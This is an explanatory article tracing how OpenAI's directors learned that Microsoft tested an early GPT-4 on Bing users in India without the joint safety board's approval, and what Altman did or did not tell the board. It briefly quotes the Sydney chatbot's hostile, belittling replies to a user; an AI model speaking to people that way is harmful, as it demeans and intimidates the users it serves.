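# How OpenAI's board learned of Microsoft's unapproved GPT-4 test in India

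## The joint safety board, OpenAI's directors and the India test

In 2022 Microsoft tested a chatbot on Bing users in India. According to later accounts, the chatbot ran on an early version of GPT-4, an OpenAI language model that had not yet been released. Microsoft also reportedly ran the test without approval from the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), which the two companies had set up to review their most capable models. According to a *Wall Street Journal* article summarised by Windows Central, one of OpenAI's directors learned of the unapproved test only from an employee, after a board meeting at which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had not mentioned it. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4.

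News reports often refer to both the DSB and OpenAI's board of directors as "the board". The DSB was a joint body of Microsoft and OpenAI that dealt with particular models. The board of directors governed OpenAI alone and could dismiss its chief executive, as it briefly did in November 2023. In a 2024 *New York Times* article reprinted by the NZ Herald, "the board" learns of the India tests through reports that Bing was acting strangely. This refers to the DSB, but a reader could think the directors learned of the tests this way.

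### What the Deployment Safety Board was for

Most public information about the DSB comes from accounts the two companies wrote about a year after the India test. Microsoft (2023) described the DSB in an account of its safety policies for the UK AI Safety Summit, an intergovernmental meeting on the risks of advanced AI. Microsoft wrote that the companies established the DSB's processes in 2021 because they expected to need a thorough safety check before release, and that they did so well before any regulator demanded one.

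Microsoft and OpenAI had jointly defined capability thresholds, and a model that crossed one had to go to the DSB before its "first release or downstream deployment". Downstream deployment presumably means building the model into a product, as Microsoft did with Bing. Teams at the companies then prepared documents for the DSB on how they had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks. The evidence could include evaluations by outsiders and adversarial testing, in which people try to make a model misbehave. Part of the review was finding out what the model could do. Afterwards Microsoft separately reviewed the finished product, where it could add further safeguards and measure whether they worked.

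Microsoft also wrote that GPT-4 had gone through the joint process but didn't say when, so its statement is equally consistent with a review in early 2023, after an unreviewed test in India.

In its own paper for the same summit, OpenAI described the DSB's power more strongly, writing that the DSB "approves decisions by either party to deploy models above a certain capability threshold". Because this covered either party, Microsoft could not clear an OpenAI model for Bing by itself. The DSB's remit did not extend to decisions about whether to train a larger model.

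In its description of the DSB, Microsoft did not name the members or say how many seats there were, how the board voted, or how it would settle disagreements between the two companies. Microsoft also did not specify the thresholds or explain what would happen if one company deployed a model without going to the DSB first. A body that "approves" deployments can presumably refuse them, but Microsoft ran Bing and OpenAI developed its models on Microsoft's computing infrastructure, so Microsoft had the practical means to halt a Bing test.

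According to the *New York Times* article, Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022, came to think that the company's safety protocols, including the DSB, rarely slowed anything down. This is one insider's impression, and neither company's summit paper includes a count of decisions to compare it with.

It is also somewhat unclear what the reviewing body was at the time. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, told the *New York Times* that "a predecessor to the safety board" had reviewed and approved the first GPT-4 technology that Microsoft released, in early 2023. Microsoft's summit paper dates the DSB's processes to 2021 and counts GPT-4 among the models that went through them. These statements can both be true if the procedures came first and the body later changed its name or form. In that case, some joint review existed during the India test, but its rules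 in 2022 may have differed from those the companies described in 2023.

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) also does not mention the DSB in its passage on OpenAI. The report names OpenAI's alignment research, OpenAI's preparedness framework and Microsoft's own internal standard as the foundation for safe deployment. The omission left outsiders with little information about how the DSB worked, though it does not prove that the companies had wound the DSB up.

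### OpenAI's directors in late 2022

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. In 2019 it created a subsidiary that could take investors' money and pay them a limited profit, and the nonprofit's board kept control of both. Confino (2023) reported in *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* that the directors answered to no shareholders and could act without consulting investors. OpenAI's charter stated their duty: "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity."

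Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board, though it had invested $13 billion in the company by late 2023. It shared in the DSB's decisions about particular models but had no vote on who ran OpenAI. The directors could remove the chief executive, but nothing in Microsoft's account of the DSB indicates that they had a part in its reviews or a right to hear the results.

Nine people sat on the board in late 2022. Lichtenberg and Ivanova (2023), in *Silicon Valley leaders are calling Sam Altman’s firing the biggest tech scandal*, listed the directors who remained in November 2023 and the three who had left earlier that year, which makes it possible to work back to the earlier membership. Three of the nine were OpenAI executives:

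- Sam Altman, the chief executive
- Greg Brockman, the president, who also chaired the board
- Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist

The other six were independent in the sense that they did not work for OpenAI:

- Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora
- Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur with a post at the RAND Corporation, a research institute
- Helen Toner, director of strategy at a Georgetown University centre on security and technology
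- Reid Hoffman, co-founder of LinkedIn, who left in 2023
- Shivon Zilis, a director at the brain-implant company Neuralink, who left in 2023
- Will Hurd, a former congressman from Texas, who left in 2023

The independent directors had a clear majority on paper, but they were not a bloc. In *OpenAI #12*, the blogger thezvi, a harsh critic of Altman, counted five of the nine directors as loyal to Altman at that stage, not including Sutskever. That is one commentator's judgement, but it is a reason not to assume that independent directors were opposed to management, or even inclined to check up on it.

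The majority also did little to help the independent directors find things out. Their main jobs were elsewhere, and the OpenAI staff who dealt with Microsoft and its use of the model ultimately worked for Altman. A director who worked at Quora or Georgetown would know what the executives told the board, what the newspapers printed and whatever an employee chose to pass on.

"We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," Toner said of the board in a 2024 podcast interview, as reported in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024). Fortune (2024) quoted a more serious charge from the same interview, that Altman had on several occasions given the directors "inaccurate information" about the company's formal safety processes. The DSB was a formal safety process, though Toner did not single it out in the quoted remarks.

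Toner helped dismiss Altman and has an obvious interest in how people judge that decision. Bret Taylor, who chaired the board after Altman's return, replied in a statement quoted by Windows Central that a review had found the dismissal was not based on concerns about product safety or security. His reply is about why the directors acted and leaves open whether Toner was right about what Altman had told them.

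### The order of events

The public launches have exact dates. The India test and the board meeting do not.

- 2022, day unknown: Microsoft runs the India test.
- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT, which runs on an older model, GPT-3.5.
- "Winter 2022", day unknown: OpenAI's board holds the meeting after which a director hears of the test.
- 7 February 2023: Microsoft launches the new Bing, with OpenAI's technology in it. The date follows from Mollman (2023), in *Microsoft is upstaging Google in A.I. now*, who wrote on a Friday that the launch had come that Tuesday.
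- 14 March 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4, a date that Digital Trends gives.

The start of the India test is hard to date, partly because Microsoft had been testing chatbots there for years. A spokesperson told Semafor that the company began trying a chat feature "based on earlier models in India in late 2020". It is unclear when an early GPT-4 replaced those models, but it is very unlikely to have been before the summer of 2022, when, according to Microsoft, OpenAI first shared its next-generation model. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 that August.

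*Fortune* (2023) found a complaint on Microsoft's support forum, dated 23 November 2022, from a user in India who had received hostile replies from a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney. *Fortune* could not confirm that the replies were authentic. If they were, and if that version of Sydney ran on GPT-4, the test was under way a week before ChatGPT came out. The complaint doesn't show which model Sydney was using, because Microsoft had used that name for its chatbot for several years.

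The date of the board meeting is even less certain. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the *Wall Street Journal*, gives "winter 2022" as the date of Altman's assurance to the directors that the DSB had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Altman's silence about India comes next in the summary, undated. It is natural to infer that both belong to the same meeting, but the summary does not state this. "Winter 2022" is also ambiguous. GPT-4 was not yet finished in the first months of 2022, which leaves December 2022 or perhaps the early weeks of 2023.

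What the director could have done depends on when they heard about the India test. In December, they would have had time to ask questions before the new Bing reached the public in February. By late February, newspapers were already reporting on Sydney's behaviour.

### Three possible failures

Accounts of the India test contain three separate allegations, though people tend to retell them as one story about something hidden from a board. Evidence for one allegation does not automatically support the others.

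Microsoft may have tested the model without the approval it needed. This allegation concerns Microsoft and the DSB, not OpenAI's directors. The published rules seem to support it fairly strongly, because giving a model to ordinary search users is hard to distinguish from a "first release", and Microsoft's description contains no exception for small trials.

OpenAI's wording required approval for the decision to deploy, and gradual release is a way of managing a deployment, so a limited trial would not be exempt. Microsoft could argue that such a trial gathers evidence about risk and so belongs before the formal review. Its summit paper lists gradual release among the safeguards for Bing's chatbot, and its 2024 report recommends starting with a small number of users for the same reason. The allegation holds if the chatbot ran on GPT-4 and if the 2022 rules resembled those the companies published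 in 2023.

OpenAI's executives may have failed to tell the directors about the test. A breach by Microsoft would not establish this, because the executives may not have known about the test themselves. Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet, reported in its coverage of a 2026 investigation by *The New Yorker* that OpenAI had advised Microsoft against the test, but that OpenAI's leadership did not hear of the deployment at the time. Both claims could be true, since someone at OpenAI could have objected to the plan without learning that Microsoft had carried it out.

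Any judgment of Altman depends on whether he knew, by the time the board met, that the test had happened and that it lacked approval. If he knew both, he kept a relevant fact from the people who were supposed to oversee him; otherwise, the fault lay in communication within OpenAI or between OpenAI and Microsoft. The same question applies to Brockman and Sutskever, who, like Altman, were both executives and directors, although the allegation usually names only Altman.

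Finally, the directors may have had no independent source of information about the company. Even with a perfectly candid chief executive, they would then have depended on one person's judgment of what was worth mentioning. It was luck that an employee told a director about the test after a meeting. Otherwise, the directors might have found out from the press, as Toner said they did with ChatGPT.

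OpenAI later changed its arrangements on this last point. ETV Bharat reported that in December 2023 the company announced an advisory group that would send its safety reports to executives and directors at the same time, and gave the directors the right to reverse the executives' decisions. OpenAI (2025) wrote that the board's Safety and Security Committee could delay a major release until the company had resolved safety concerns. The committee has also gained technical expertise. According to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026), its new members include Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI employee who founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on keeping AI in line with human interests.

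These changes make it harder for an executive to withhold a safety report. They would help less with a repeat of the India test, because if a partner skips the review, there may be no report to send. Someone would still need to notice the missed review and tell the directors.

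## What was public before 2025

The India test became public in stages. In February 2023 people outside Microsoft found complaints from Indian users of a chatbot called Sydney. In June 2024 a former OpenAI employee alleged that the test had involved GPT-4 and had gone ahead without the DSB's approval. Microsoft denied this, then reversed itself within days. Before 2025, nobody had reported how OpenAI's directors learned of the test, although their dispute with Altman over what he told them had been public since November 2023.

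### Sydney's earlier users

On 20 February 2023, about two weeks after Microsoft launched the new Bing, Ben Schmidt of the data-mapping company Nomic posted a link to the thread on Microsoft's support forum where the Indian user had complained on 23 November 2022. Bing's new chatbot was already notorious, and the *New York Times* had just published on its front page a conversation in which it told the columnist Kevin Roose that its real name was Sydney and that it loved him.

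*‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) described the exchange. The user, Deepa Gupta, wrote that Sydney "became rude" after Gupta compared it to a robot named Sofia. When Gupta threatened to report it, the chatbot allegedly replied, "No one will listen to you or believe you." In *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, the software developer Willison quoted another of its replies, "I am perfect and superior", and thought the misbehaviour was the same as what Bing's users were seeing in February. Semafor found a second forum user who wanted the bot "removed or fixed completely", and a customer service representative who asked whether the problem involved Bing.

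The complaints don't seem to have reached many people at Microsoft. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran the company's advertising and web services, tweeted that Sydney had been running "in several markets for a year with no one complaining". He later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases.

Microsoft's executives were arguing at the time for testing in public. NYU Stern's *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* quotes the vice president Yusuf Mehdi, who told Axios that month, "You can't build the perfect product in a lab." Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that a laboratory could never have turned up behaviour like Sydney's. They may well have been right about laboratories, but a user in India had apparently turned up the same behaviour three months earlier, and public testing is only useful if somebody reads the complaints.

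When the Verge asked about Sydney, Microsoft spokesperson Caitlin Roulston said that the Indian tests dated from late 2020 and used "earlier models". Semafor received much the same answer. Futurism received nearly the same sentence, but it dated the start of testing to "more than a year ago" and did not mention India.

Roulston's sentence describes what Microsoft started testing in 2020, before GPT-4 existed. It doesn't identify the model that answered Gupta in November 2022, so it doesn't establish that the Indian users had met an older and weaker system, though a reader could easily take it that way. "Earlier" could also describe an unfinished version of GPT-4, which would have preceded the version Microsoft put into Bing in February 2023.

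The name Sydney doesn't help identify the model either, because Microsoft had used it for years. The similarity between the November and February replies is weak evidence that the same model produced both, since Microsoft could have trained two different models on similar example conversations.

In February 2023 few outsiders had reason to ask about GPT-4, because OpenAI had not released it and the press generally described the new Bing as powered by ChatGPT. In the following months, Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* summarised a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of building a Bing chatbot on the unreleased GPT-4. According to the summary, the warning was about the Bing rollout in general. The article showed that Microsoft had worked with GPT-4 before its release and that OpenAI had misgivings,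 but it did not reveal that users in India had been talking to the model.

### Kokotajlo's account

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, made the connection publicly that June. He helped organise an open letter, published on 4 June, in which thirteen current and former employees of AI companies asked for the right to warn the public about risks. Roose, the columnist whose conversation with Sydney had made the front page, interviewed him for the *New York Times*.

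In the article, which the NZ Herald reprinted, Kokotajlo's account of India takes up a single paragraph. It contains four claims, and he had a different basis for each:

- Microsoft quietly tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022. This was largely public already.
- The new version contained the unreleased GPT-4. Roose attributes this to what "some OpenAI employees believed".
- Microsoft had not obtained the DSB's approval. Kokotajlo said that he "was told" this, and Roose does not name who told him.
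- The DSB found out from a series of reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely. Roose does not explain how Kokotajlo knew this.

So Kokotajlo was mostly passing on what colleagues had said. OpenAI had hired him to forecast AI progress, and nothing in the article suggests that he sat on the DSB or handled its paperwork. When he left, he refused to sign a nondisparagement agreement, even though he expected this to cost him equity worth about $1.7 million. That is a reason to think he was sincere, but his information was still mostly secondhand.

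His last claim is the hardest to place in time. Microsoft opened the new Bing to a limited group in February 2023 and to more people later, so "more broadly" could refer to either step. The DSB could have delayed the launch if it learned of the test before February, but could only have limited the expansion if it learned from the February headlines. Either way, the DSB was a joint body, so some people at OpenAI presumably knew about the test by then. Kokotajlo did not say whether Altman was one of them, and he did not mention OpenAI's directors.

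The story made little impression at first. On the day of the letter, Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* told readers hoping for "jaw-dropping allegations" that they would be disappointed. It pointed out that India was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint and that Microsoft denied it. It attributed the lack of detail to confidentiality agreements that prevented the signatories from saying more. Kokotajlo's statement that day, reproduced in Zvi's *OpenAI #8*, is about safety research, exit agreements and the lack of outside oversight. Neither the statement nor the open letter mentions India.

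### Microsoft's denial and its reversal

Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw said the India tests had not used GPT-4 "or any OpenAI models". His denial went further than Roulston's statement the year before.

He also said that a predecessor of the DSB had approved the early 2023 release. He and Kokotajlo could be describing the same decision, since reviewers who approved the wider release also did nothing to stop it. The two men disagreed about what had happened in India before that decision.

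The newsletter Transformer reported in its issue of 7 June 2024 that Microsoft had at first denied Kokotajlo's claim to the *New York Times*, "but after publication it admitted" that he was telling the truth. The denial still stood on 4 June, so Microsoft must have reversed it within about three days.

According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, Microsoft confirmed the use of GPT-4 only after *The New Yorker* published its investigation in April 2026. This is almost certainly a mistake, because Transformer had reported the confirmation nearly two years earlier. Madhyamam mentions Shaw's denial to the *New York Times* in the previous sentence, so the likeliest explanation is that it confused *The New Yorker* with the *New York Times*. Microsoft may have repeated the confirmation in 2026.

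Exactly what Microsoft admitted is less clear. Transformer and Madhyamam both paraphrase the company, and Transformer's version is broader. It summarises Kokotajlo's claim that OpenAI "let Microsoft use GPT-4 in India" without a safety board's approval, and reports that Microsoft conceded it. The natural reading is that Microsoft conceded both the use of GPT-4 and the lack of approval. Madhyamam reports only that Microsoft confirmed testing GPT-4 on Bing in India. The use of GPT-4 is therefore well established, but Microsoft's admission that it lacked approval depends on Transformer's wording. Neither outlet reports that Microsoft accepted Kokotajlo's charge that the DSB did not act.

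Neither explains why Shaw got it wrong. He may have relied on colleagues who did not know which model the test had used, which would suggest poor record-keeping at Microsoft, or somebody may have misled him or the newspaper. The NZ Herald's reprint still carries the original denial without the correction, so a reader who finds the story there will think that Microsoft disputes it.

### The official explanations of Altman's removal

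By the time Kokotajlo spoke, OpenAI's former directors, its new directors and the law firm WilmerHale had all publicly explained the November 2023 removal. None of their published explanations mentions India.

In its brief original announcement, the board accused Altman of failing to be "consistently candid in his communications", a phrase quoted in techyes' *Openai safety concerns agi*, and said it no longer had confidence in his ability to lead OpenAI. The directors gave no examples, so employees, investors and the press had to guess what he had not been candid about.

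WilmerHale then investigated on behalf of OpenAI's reconstituted board. Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, reported that the firm's lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and examined 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings on 8 March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that a breakdown in trust between Altman and the previous board led to his removal, that the directors were entitled to dismiss him, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors did not give him a chance to respond to their concerns before they acted. The summary does not identify the incidents that damaged trust.

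Toner went further in her podcast interview, released on 28 May 2024, a week before the *New York Times* article. Hetzner reported that she accused Altman of "withholding information, misrepresenting things that were happening at the company" and sometimes "outright lying to the board".

If Altman knew about the India test and didn't tell the board, he withheld information. That fits less well with Toner's separate charge that he gave the board inaccurate information about safety processes, since not mentioning a test is different from describing it falsely. The assurance about three GPT-4 enhancements, which Hagey reported in 2025, is a closer match. Even if the India test fits Toner's 2024 remarks, that doesn't show she was referring to it.

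The WilmerHale summary states that Altman's removal "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security". That is consistent with a director having thought the Bing chatbot harmless, or at worst rude, and still having objected that Altman did not mention a test that breached the company's own safety review process. That objection is about whether the board could rely on him to keep it informed, and it would be equally serious if the model had turned out to be safe.

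The rest of WilmerHale's sentence supports this reading. It also rules out the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, and its statements to investors, customers and business partners, but it does not mention statements to the board. Toner and WilmerHale both said that trust had broken down, so their explanations are closer than her public argument with the new board suggests. Toner rejected the theory that a technical breakthrough had frightened the directors, and said that they could no longer believe what Altman told them.

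One objection to this reading is that if the directors lost trust in Altman partly because of what he told them about safety reviews, then safety was at least in the background, and the summary's flat denial would mislead readers. Without a list of incidents, outsiders can't tell whether WilmerHale considered the India test a matter of candour, thought it unimportant, or never came across it.

The India test could hardly have caused Altman's removal by itself, since the directors fired him almost a year later. Toner explained the delay by saying that Altman "could always come up with some kind of innocuous-sounding explanation" when directors raised a concern, and that the four who dismissed him lost faith in him only after years of this. She also described a more immediate cause. In October 2023 she co-published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with that of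 its rival Anthropic, and she said that Altman then lied to other directors to try to force her off the board, when they were already seriously discussing whether to fire him.

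## The 2025 accounts by Keach Hagey and Karen Hao

Most of what outsiders know about how OpenAI's directors learned of the India test comes from *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey. *The Optimist* (Hagey, 2025) covers Altman's life and his removal in November 2023. The book came out on 20 May 2025, but the *Journal* had published an excerpt, *The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI*, in March. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, a broader and more critical history of the company, came out the same day as Hagey's book.

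Two of the excerpt's complaints about Altman and the DSB are that, in 2022, he told the directors something false about the DSB's approvals and did not tell them about the India test. The two date from roughly the same time and are easy to confuse, but the evidence for the false statement is much stronger than the evidence that the silence was deliberate.

### Three enhancements, one approval

In winter 2022 Altman assured OpenAI's board that the DSB had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* quotes a description of them as "somewhat controversial". Toner asked for documentation. According to TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025), a detailed summary of Hagey's reporting, the DSB turned out to have approved only one of the three.

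Neither summary explains what the enhancements were, or whether OpenAI had already put the other two into use. The second point affects how serious the error was. If the two were only planned, the DSB could still have reviewed them, and the false assurance might have done no practical harm. If they were in use, the directors believed a safety check had taken place when it hadn't.

The directors had a particular reason to care about the DSB's approval. A director who can't evaluate a model has very little to go on without a reliable answer about whether the people responsible for evaluating it have approved it. TBPN Digest reports that Toner and McCauley were frustrated because they lacked the technical depth to judge how risky the GPT models were. Altman and Brockman repeatedly blocked safety specialists whom other directors wanted to add, among them Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy,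 and the board deadlocked for a year over which expert to choose.

Toner made much the same point in her 2024 podcast interview, though she didn't mention the enhancements. She said that Altman's inaccurate information made it "basically impossible for the board to know" how well the safety processes were working (quoted in *Ex-OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was briefly ousted as CEO*, 2024).

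Altman was at best careless, because he was wrong about two of the three enhancements and was speaking to people who depended on the answer. He may have made an honest mistake, since a chief executive usually hears about approvals from colleagues and could confuse a change the DSB was still discussing with one it had cleared. Toner could check whether the DSB had approved each enhancement, and she asked for the paperwork.

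### The six-hour meeting

According to TBPN Digest's summary, Microsoft launched the India test at around the same time, without formal sign-off from the DSB. OpenAI's board later met for six hours, and neither Altman nor Brockman mentioned the breach. One of the independent directors heard about it afterwards in a hallway conversation. Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception* adds that an employee told the director. Neither summary names the director, but Madhyamam's coverage of the 2026 *New Yorker* investigation identifies her as Tasha McCauley.

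Only TBPN Digest, of the summaries discussed here, mentions the six hours, the hallway and Brockman's silence, and it is careless in places, misspelling both McCauley's name and Cotra's. The core of the story doesn't depend on those details, since Windows Central gives the same outline from the same article.

It is unclear whether Altman gave his assurance about the enhancements at the six-hour meeting or at another time. If he gave it earlier and Toner had already asked for the documents, he went into the meeting knowing that a director was checking the DSB's approvals, and it would be hard to attribute his silence about a skipped review to forgetfulness. If he gave it at the meeting, he brought up the DSB's approvals but did not mention that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 without one. Altman looks best if nobody had made an issue of the DSB by the time of the meeting and he gave the assurance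 later.

Ilya Sutskever's part is also puzzling. As chief scientist, he was about as likely as anyone to know where GPT-4 was running, yet the summaries blame only Altman and Brockman for saying nothing. He may have missed the meeting. If he attended and knew about the test, Altman's silence was less unusual than it looks, because Sutskever, who later voted to remove him, also said nothing. If he attended and didn't know, it is somewhat easier to believe that Altman didn't know either.

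The summaries give the least detail about what happened next. None mentions a director going back to Altman to ask whether he had known, though that was the obvious step and his answer would be better evidence than later inference. They present the episode as one of several that led the directors to distrust him, without describing how anyone reacted at the time.

Some retellings changed the story. Business Today (2025), under the heading "The India link", wrote that tensions rose after OpenAI released GPT-4 "without full board approval". But in Hagey's account, Microsoft ran a test without the DSB's approval. thezvi wrote that Altman "allowed" Microsoft to launch the test, which would mean he knew beforehand and could have prevented it. In the other summaries, the only accusation against him is that he failed to tell the board.

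Readers of the excerpt also disagreed about how much the India test mattered. Al-Sibai's *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI* traced the removal to the OpenAI Startup Fund, a $175 million venture fund that Altman turned out to own personally, and did not mention India. thezvi included the test among the key facts but judged Altman most harshly for telling Sutskever that McCauley thought Toner should leave the board, when McCauley had not said so.

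In the summer of 2023, one of the directors overheard a mention of the fund at a dinner party. When the directors looked into it, executives first described Altman's ownership as a temporary tax measure, then said it had been faster to set the fund up that way. TBPN Digest notes that Altman took no fees or share of the profits, so the arrangement may have been harmless. Still, after the India test, this was the second time in about a year that the directors had learned something significant by chance.

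Hagey's account of Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, offers a partial explanation for why nobody had told the directors about India sooner. When Murati complained to Altman about his management, he brought the head of human resources to their one-on-one meetings for weeks, until she made clear that she did not intend to share her feedback with the board. An executive would hesitate to approach a director after that. However, the summaries don't date these meetings, which may have happened too late to explain the delay.

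### Whether Hao is a second source

The 2025 retellings of the hallway conversation come from Hagey's reporting. They don't show what Hao found out about who told whom, what Altman knew or how the directors responded. *Empire of AI* would be most valuable here as independent confirmation of the conversation, but the fact that the two books came out together and reached similar conclusions about Altman doesn't show that Hao confirmed it. The account should be attributed to Hagey alone until someone compares it with what Hao wrote about the India test.

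Justin Hendrix, who interviewed Hao for Tech Policy Press, said she had conducted 300 interviews with around 260 people. About 90 of them were current or former OpenAI insiders, and another 40 came from Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Scale AI. She also used correspondence and documents, and drew on seven years of reporting. PrometheusRoot's *The Optimist* puts Hagey's total at more than 250 interviews. For the part about the removal, TBPN Digest and Al-Sibai both refer to dozens of interviews with people involved.

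These totals are a poor guide to how well either writer could establish what happened after one board meeting. *The Optimist* is a full biography, so many of Hagey's interviews must have been about other parts of Altman's life. Hao's range was even wider, and The Nation (2025) quotes her opening declaration that "this is not a corporate book". Only two people took part in the hallway conversation, so anyone else who could describe it must have heard about it from one of them, directly or through others. At most a few dozen people could have known what Altman did or didn't say in the meeting.

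Hao's interviews at Microsoft could matter more than either total. OpenAI's directors could explain how they learned of the test, but not why the Bing team went ahead, whether it knew it needed the DSB's approval, or whom it had told at OpenAI. Somebody at Microsoft might know all of that. Hendrix's figures combine Microsoft with four other companies, so it is unclear how many people at Microsoft Hao spoke to or what they worked on.

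There are signs that Hagey and Hao had sources in common. Wikipedia's article on *Empire of AI*, citing a review, says they relied on similar sources. Fortune (2025) cites an article by Hao in *The Atlantic* on Murati's doubts about Altman, and Murati is also central to Hagey's story. thezvi presumed from the excerpt's content and timing that Murati had talked to Hagey, but added that this was not based on private knowledge.

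Murati would have been in a good position to know what the DSB had approved. The account of the hallway conversation more likely came from the director, the employee or a colleague one of them told. If the same director described it to the two writers, both books would rest on one person's memory. Board minutes, or an email in which someone told Altman about the test before the meeting, would be better confirmation.

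Testimony from Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis or Will Hurd would also help, because they left the board before the removal and have no need to justify it.

Hagey also seems to have had access to Altman. *OpenAI Saga Part 4*, a blogger's retelling, lists Altman among the major sources whom Hagey pursued for over a year. That access would have given him a chance to dispute the story before publication, but it doesn't show that he accepted any claim he left unanswered, or even that Hagey asked him about the six-hour meeting.

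### What Altman's silence shows

Altman's silence amounts to concealment only if he knew by the time of the meeting that Microsoft had run the test without approval, and realised that the directors would want to hear about it.

Altman seems more likely than not to have known about the test. At least one OpenAI employee knew by the end of the meeting. GPT-4 was the company's most important unreleased product, and Microsoft was its most important partner. If OpenAI had advised Microsoft against the test, as Madhyamam reported in 2026, someone there was already following the plan. A chief executive would normally hear fairly quickly that Microsoft had gone ahead anyway.

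This is all inferred from his position, though, and Madhyamam also reported that OpenAI's leadership did not learn of the deployment at the time. That may only mean that the executives did not know about the test when it began. Altman could have found out a few weeks later, before the meeting.

He could also have known only part of the story, and less than the employee in the hallway. Microsoft had been testing chatbots in India since 2020, so he might have known about a Bing test there without realising that it now ran on GPT-4. Or he might have known that it used GPT-4 and assumed that the DSB had approved it. Confusion about the test is plausible, since Microsoft's spokesperson got the model wrong in 2024, before the company reversed its denial.

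If Altman did know, he seems to have had a duty to tell the directors. The published descriptions of the DSB mention no such duty, but the directors relied on him for information about the company. Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* quotes Toner describing the chief executive as "your main source of information about the company". Altman had also cited the DSB's approvals to reassure the directors about the enhancements, so he could hardly treat it as a minor detail that Microsoft had gone without approval.

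Altman's best defence is probably that the episode looked minor. Even a long board meeting can have a crowded agenda, and no board hears about every problem with a partner. The test was limited to one country, on a search engine that already had experimental chatbots. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, later testified that the model did not pose a huge risk, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. But she thought the incident mattered because the company needed reliable safety processes before the technology became more powerful. A director could easily have agreed with her on both points, and would have wanted to know about the test.

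thezvi argued that the test was serious in its own right, because its results entered the training data of later models and so "plausibly had permanent effects on all future AIs". This seems like a better argument about the public launch in February 2023. Sydney's most famous conversations date from then, whereas the Indian complaints sat on a support forum for three months before outsiders noticed them.

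Altman might instead have regarded the breach as Microsoft's affair, since Microsoft ran Bing and started the test. He may have wanted to settle the matter with the company before taking it to his own board. That could reasonably explain a short delay, but it is a weaker reason for never telling the board, and the summaries contain no sign that he raised the matter later. If Microsoft could skip the joint review without consequences, the directors had less protection than they thought, whichever company was to blame.

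None of the summaries includes a reply from Altman about the India test, although *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* does report his statement that he did not benefit from the Startup Fund. Before Hagey connected Altman with the India test, two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan, had written to him about GPT-4's use in India without a safety board's approval, and about Microsoft's denial and change of position. OpenAI's general response to its former directors was to cite the WilmerHale review. Toner and McCauley contributed to that review and could have brought up the six-hour meeting, but the published summary of the findings doesn't show whether they did.

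Windows Central mentions a rebuttal by OpenAI's lead counsel, but it concerns the 2023 dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, not the India test. Altman had reportedly told Murati that the legal department had exempted GPT-4 Turbo from DSB review, and the lawyer denied having said so.

thezvi thought that Hagey's reporting left only two possibilities, at least one of which had to be true: either the directors had a duty to dismiss Altman, or they were "outright lying about what happened". For the India test, at least, there is another. The director may have described the hallway conversation quite truthfully and still have been wrong to conclude that Altman was hiding something, because she could report what he left out of the meeting but not what he knew.

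The false assurance about the enhancements makes the less charitable reading more plausible, because someone who has misinformed directors about the DSB's approvals deserves less benefit of the doubt when he fails to mention that one is missing. But this argument rests on Altman's general conduct, so it can't prove that he knew about the missing approval when the six-hour meeting began. It could still persuade a director to stop trusting him, which may be enough for a board to replace a chief executive.

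## The 2026 reporting and court testimony

In April 2026, *The New Yorker* reportedly identified Tasha McCauley as the director in the hallway. She had already given sworn testimony in a lawsuit, where she agreed that Altman's failure to tell the board about the India test was one of the reasons for his removal in November 2023. Altman testified in the same case in May, but the live coverage of his testimony includes no question about India.

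### The New Yorker investigation

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published their investigation on 7 April 2026. According to Madhyamam, they used more than 100 interviews and a set of internal documents, including memos by Sutskever and by Dario Amodei, a former OpenAI executive who now runs its rival Anthropic. It is unclear which of these sources the India passage relies on. Amodei had left OpenAI well before 2022, so his memos are unlikely to cover the India test. Sutskever was still at OpenAI in 2022 and later sent the board a 52-page memo about Altman. But the passage that *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) quotes from that memo is about lying and setting executives against each other, not India.

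McCauley had sat on the board since 2018. She could recall what she was told in the hallway, but she was much less able to say what Microsoft had arranged with OpenAI. She also voted to dismiss Altman, so she isn't a neutral witness.

Madhyamam states that OpenAI's leadership did not hear of the deployment at the time. "Leadership" may mean only the directors, since the article's next sentence is about McCauley and the board meeting. If so, the statement repeats the complaint against Altman and does not excuse him.

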